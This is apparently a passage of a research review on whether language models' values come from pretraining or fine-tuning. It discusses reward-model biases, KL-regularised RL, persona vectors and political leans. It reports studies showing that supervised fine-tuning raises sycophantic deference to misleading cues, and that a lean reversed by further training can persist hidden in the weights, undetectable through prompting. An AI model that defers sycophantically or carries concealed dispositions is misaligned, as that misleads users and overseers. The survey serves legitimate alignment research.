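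The parts of a network that produce moral answers may handle evaluative judgement in general, not morality specifically. Liga (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, compared pairs of phrases that differed in a moral standard with pairs that differed in prudence, etiquette, beauty or strength of evidence. In all 14 models, the components that changed the moral answer were also used for the other kinds of judgement. When the prompt included the word "morally", these components accounted for the same share of the effect in moral pairs as in the others.

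### Representing a value and holding it

Yu and colleagues conclude that their models have a structured moral geometry and do more than imitate moral language. Their evidence supports this, but a model can represent a moral distinction without favouring either side of it. Suppose a corpus contains a general's memoir and a pacifist's pamphlet that both discuss a deserter. The general condemns the deserter for lacking loyalty, and the pacifist denies that loyalty matters. A network has to represent loyalty to predict both texts well, and the same representation helps with each.

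Representing a trait is different from having it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for several personas, including an "evil" one, appear early in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B and stay stable. It is more plausible that the base model has learned to write as both evil and caring characters than that it is itself both evil and caring.

Steering can't show that a model holds a value either, because it reveals how an answer changes when someone strengthens a concept inside the network, not how strong that concept is by default. Researchers would need to find that the model favours the same side across different wordings, speakers and conversations. *Where is the Mind?* sets a similar standard for personas, which it defines as stable profiles with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. It allows that many characters a model can play may be too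 short-lived to qualify. By this standard, Olmo 3's average stance on welfare is a weak disposition, and its verdicts on the moral stories mostly don't reflect values of its own.

The most favourable evidence for values in base models comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a base model label many moral cases and searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model's own predictions. No person supplies the right answers. On two collections of moral judgements, the labels were more accurate than those from ordinary base models and chatbots. The method also made less than half as many socially biased errors.

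Base models contain enough information to reproduce many human moral judgements, and a poor score on a questionnaire can greatly underestimate what they have learned. But accuracy here means agreement with people's labels, and a network could learn which acts people condemn in the same way as it learns which dishes they like. Recovering these judgements took an elaborate search, which suggests that an ordinary prompt doesn't reliably bring them out.

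## How much survives fine-tuning

In *Alignment Pretraining*, a 25-point gap between two models remained after identical fine-tuning, so post-training did not replace everything pretraining had left behind. This counts against a weaker defense of neutrality, which accepts that base models lean but holds that the lean is harmless because post-training decides which values the finished assistant expresses.

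*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning leaves no untouched core, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The paper therefore rejects another defence of neutrality, that post-training only adds a thin layer of refusals and politeness to a neutral core. Some restrictions are separate from the weights, however. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is censored partly by its weights and partly by filters that run alongside it, so switching off the filters leaves the censorship in the weights.

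Fine-tuning that changes a model's weights could in principle overwrite any lean toward certain values that the model learned in pretraining. Whether it does depends on the training method and the data.

### What ties a fine-tuned model to its starting point

The loss for supervised fine-tuning has no term for the base model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) explains that this loss is lowest when the model gives the target answer a probability of one, whichever base model it started from. But that applies only to prompts in the fine-tuning data. On other prompts, the model's answer depends on how the network generalises, and its starting point can matter a great deal.

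Reinforcement learning with a reward model usually includes the starting model in its objective. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise:

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀ is the starting model, and r(y) is the answer's reward. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a larger β makes it weaker. To find the best π, define:

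π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals (log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)) / β. Since Z doesn't depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, the maximum is at π = π*.

The starting probability π₀(y) is therefore a factor in the final one. Suppose a model can call a strike "justified" or "harmful", and the reward for "harmful" is one point higher. The table shows the probability of "harmful" after training.

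| Starting probability of "harmful" | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |

To make the two words equally likely, a developer needs a reward difference more than five times as large in the second row as in the first. But if the penalty is weak enough, the higher-scoring answer becomes the more likely one from any starting probability above zero, so a lean can be hard to remove without being permanent.

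The starting model in this formula has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty helps preserve a tendency from pretraining only if supervised fine-tuning left it in place. But pretraining can also affect the reward, because developers normally build the reward model from a pretrained language model.

### Freedom and love

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. It used 54 prompts that asked for a one-word answer. Half were versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked for the worst thing.

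The researchers scored words from a psychological dictionary as answers. Some words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern agency, the pursuit of individual goals. Others, such as "love" and "family", concern communion, or relationships with other people. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. They reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so they can't just reflect how familiar each model was with the words.

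On average, both the Llama-based and the Gemma-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 and 0.

Results for the five moral foundations were less clear. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so those rankings aren't evidence of approval. The difference clearly reversed only for care.

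The agency and communion difference was present before fine-tuning. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern.

They also used the formula in reverse. If a reward could turn one model into another, the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities would show which answers that reward favours. They weighted this ratio by how probable the answer was in either model, so that tokens neither model would write didn't dominate. A reward that turned Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B would rank "Freedom" first and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models,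 with 1 to 70 billion weights, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. When they varied the number of pairs using a larger dataset, it took about 100,000 to offset most of the difference.

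That figure doesn't apply to every model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the Llama one after 106,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's training method deliberately preserves the starting model's ability to write text, which may preserve its preferences too.

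The study doesn't identify which pretraining choice caused the difference. Llama and Gemma differ in their tokenizers and design as well as their data, so the difference can't be attributed to a particular data filter or mixture. The reward models in the training experiment also started from instruction-tuned versions, which the two models' developers had post-trained differently. The difference probably began in pretraining, since it matches the one between the pretrained models, but the match doesn't show how much of the remaining gap came from there.

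The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which may also have limited how much the models could change. They measured the reward models' scores for single words but didn't use the models to train a chatbot, so it is unclear whether a preference for "freedom" over "love" would noticeably affect a chatbot's advice about leaving a marriage.

### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

Another way to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning is to fine-tune different base models on each other's data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this with OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned each model three times on its own instruction dataset and three times on the other's, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where mentioning a figure of 74 percent pulls an answer towards it.

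Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same base resembled each other more than models fine-tuned on the same instructions. They used a score that is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping by base model scored 0.10, grouping by instructions 0.03, and random grouping 0.01, so even the best grouping was loose. The same pattern appeared among versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned more thoroughly.

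The base models showed little bias. On a test of whether people judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, OLMo's score was 0.04 before fine-tuning and −0.32 after, while T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instructions, most of the fine-tuned models kept the direction of bias associated with their base model. A base model can apparently carry a tendency that shows only after fine-tuning, a possibility that *The Political Preferences of LLMs* couldn't rule out for politics. But these are cognitive biases rather than values, and the training text may not be the cause, since OLMo and T5 also have different architectures.

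Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied something closer to a value: how a language model balances honesty against kindness. In one scenario, an expert baker thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five and has to choose what to tell the friend. The researchers fitted a psychological model of polite speech to the language models' answers to estimate how much weight the speaker gives to being informative and to being kind.

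In one study, researchers trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on two preference datasets with two training methods, for eight combinations in all. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Training on the dataset that emphasised harmlessness led the models to give more weight to kindness. But Qwen gave more weight than Llama to being informative with every dataset and method, and the two models didn't converge.

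One training method did bring all four of its combinations to a similar value on another measure, the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. Both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the remaining differences could come from earlier post-training as easily as from pretraining.

### How quickly fine-tuning sets opinions

The best support for the fallback position comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models. At intervals throughout training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Fine-tuning on WildChat made both models' answers more neutral, and fine-tuning on Alpaca made them more supportive, probably because 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

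The WildChat and Alpaca datasets were designed to improve how models follow instructions, not to teach opinions about immigration. Post-training can therefore replace an unintended political lean from pretraining with another unintended one.

Evidence from much larger models also points to supervised fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Their results on safety tests were very similar to those of the released models. The paper credits the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and warns against assuming that the same holds for other model families. The comparison shows that later stages added little, but it can't separate the contribution of pretraining from that of supervised fine-tuning.

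Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing fine-tuning examples with an unwanted trait often does surprisingly little to reduce the trait in the model. Pretraining might be supplying the trait, or the remaining examples might carry it in a less obvious form. The follow-up discusses seven hypotheses, so the filters' failure alone isn't good evidence that the trait comes from pretraining.

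Supervised fine-tuning can also produce a disposition that the base model barely shows. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether misleading cues, such as a suggested wrong answer, could change a model's answers to questions it could answer correctly. Base models almost never followed the cues. In a comparison of successive training stages, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of changed answers from 5.3 to 57.7 percent. Huang and Cai found much more deference in Olmo 3's base model, but they tested moral verdicts, and midtraining had already exposed that model to example instructions.

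### Whether preference training changes values

Bhatia and colleagues tested three preference-training methods on two popular datasets and concluded that preference training rarely changes the values set by supervised fine-tuning. They say this is because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style and length, and seldom take opposite sides of an issue.

The paper's figures show larger changes than this conclusion suggests. Training on one of the datasets raised the share of answers in favour of immigration by 2 to 18 percentage points, depending on the method. On climate change, the share of supportive answers rose by as much as 27 points. By comparison, supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised support for immigration by 15 points, which the paper treats as an example of how fine-tuning sets values.

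To give preference training a clearer signal, they wrote pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, for 9,453 prompts. The effect then depended on the method:

| Method | Change in support for immigration when training rewards supportive answers |
|---|---|
| PPO, with a separate reward model and a KL penalty | 0 points |
| DPO, trained directly on the pairs | +53 points |
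| SimPO, a variant without a reference model | +15 points |

When the researchers rewarded opposing answers instead, PPO again changed almost nothing, and DPO moved the model only partway toward those answers. We would expect this from the KL formula, which DPO also uses in a different form, because the supervised model had given opposing answers a low probability. Weakening PPO's penalty allowed larger changes. These experiments don't test what pretraining contributes.

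Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that preference training clearly changed a real assistant, Olmo 3 7B. Its safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO, the preference-training stage. The researchers could also predict, without running the training, which values would change most. For each preference pair, they took the difference in the network's internal activity between the preferred and rejected answers and measured how closely it matched a direction associated with each value. The predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

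But most of the change came from DPO making Olmo less likely to refuse requests. Many safety-related values tend to appear alongside refusals, so a change in compliance looked like a broad change in character. This provides little evidence about whether post-training altered the political stances that Olmo 3's base model shares with its corpus.

### Reversing a lean and what it leaves behind

Two studies from October 2026 tested how easily further training can reverse a model's lean. Liu and colleagues used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They trained eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of the two parties' answers. The model at one extreme never gave the Democrats' answer, and the model at the other gave it 99 percent of the time. The researchers then trained all eleven again.

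A second round of supervised fine-tuning could bring every version back to an even balance using a corpus in which each party supplied between 40 and 60 percent of the answers. DPO on evenly balanced data left the models close to where they had started. DPO could correct an extreme lean only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other party. Some training sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, couldn't restore an even balance with any mixture of the two parties' answers.

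A political lean can also persist in a model's weights after further training reverses it. Liu and colleagues studied models that leaned Republican after a first stage of fine-tuning and Democratic after a second. When they partly undid the weight changes from the second stage, 59 percent of the answers that had matched the Democrats' switched to match the Republicans'. The figure was 1 percent for models that had leaned Democratic after both stages. Yet the reversed models were hard to sway with prompts, so someone who only talked to them would probably not have noticed the earlier lean. Both leans in this experiment came from fine-tuning, and a lean acquired over trillions of pretraining tokens might behave differently.

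Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to take one side of cultural disagreements, such as whether to put individual choice or the group first. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions long before they had seen every training example once, even where a model had initially leaned the other way. This is strong evidence that a little fine-tuning can overwrite a default answer when the training examples consistently favor one side.

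The training also damaged the models' ability to express the other side when instructed to. Refusals explained only a small part of this loss. The main cause was that the models could no longer identify which answer matched the view they had been asked to take. Further training on that task restored much of the ability and mostly left the new default view in place. A model's default view and the range of views it can express are therefore partly separate. A base model that can continue both a slaveholder's speech and an abolitionist's could lose some of that range in post-training.

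Dierking and colleagues propose a training method that maximises reward while keeping the mix of perspectives in a model's answers close to a chosen target. A developer who uses it has to decide how often each perspective should appear, which again raises the question of whether to count people, texts or views.

Fine-tuning data can pass on a lean even when it contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues had pairs of models with opposite leans answer questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up their teachers' leans, even when teacher and student came from different model families. In Cloud, Le and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning, a hidden trait mostly did not pass between different base models. The two results are hard to reconcile, though one possible explanation is that a teacher's lean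 also shows in which of Liu's questions it gets wrong.

### Where the studies still disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Bhatia and colleagues looked at the positions a model takes on contested topics, Christian and colleagues at the scores a reward model gives to words, and Liu and colleagues at how much data it takes to undo a leaning. A chatbot could answer neutrally about immigration after training on WildChat while a reward model built from the same base model still ranked "freedom" above "love".

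Supervised fine-tuning seems to set a model's position quickly on subjects where the examples favor one view, while the base model has more influence on other subjects. This fits the persona selection model, which holds that examples shift weight among characters the network has already learned. It also fits the KL formula, since a small reward is enough to bring out a view that already has a high probability under the starting model.

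Base models may also differ less than the contrast between Llama and Gemma suggests. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly models represent 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The similarities between values followed much the same pattern across four Olmo and Qwen base models, with an average correlation of 0.84. But two models can both represent honesty as closer to fairness than to obedience and still differ in how they prioritize honesty.

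The results of Itzhak and colleagues and those of Bhatia and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Both groups fine-tuned two kinds of base model on two instruction datasets. Itzhak and colleagues found that the base model mattered more than the dataset, while Bhatia and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen both followed the dataset. The reason could be that instruction data contains opinions about immigration but few examples relevant to anchoring. Other possible reasons are that OLMo and T5 differ more from each other than Llama and Qwen do, or that Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights while Bhatia and colleagues trained all of the model's weights.

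Measuring both opinions and cognitive biases in the same set of models would test the first explanation. Finding out how much of any remaining difference comes from the pretraining text would also require base models with the same architecture and tokenizer, which none of these pairs had.
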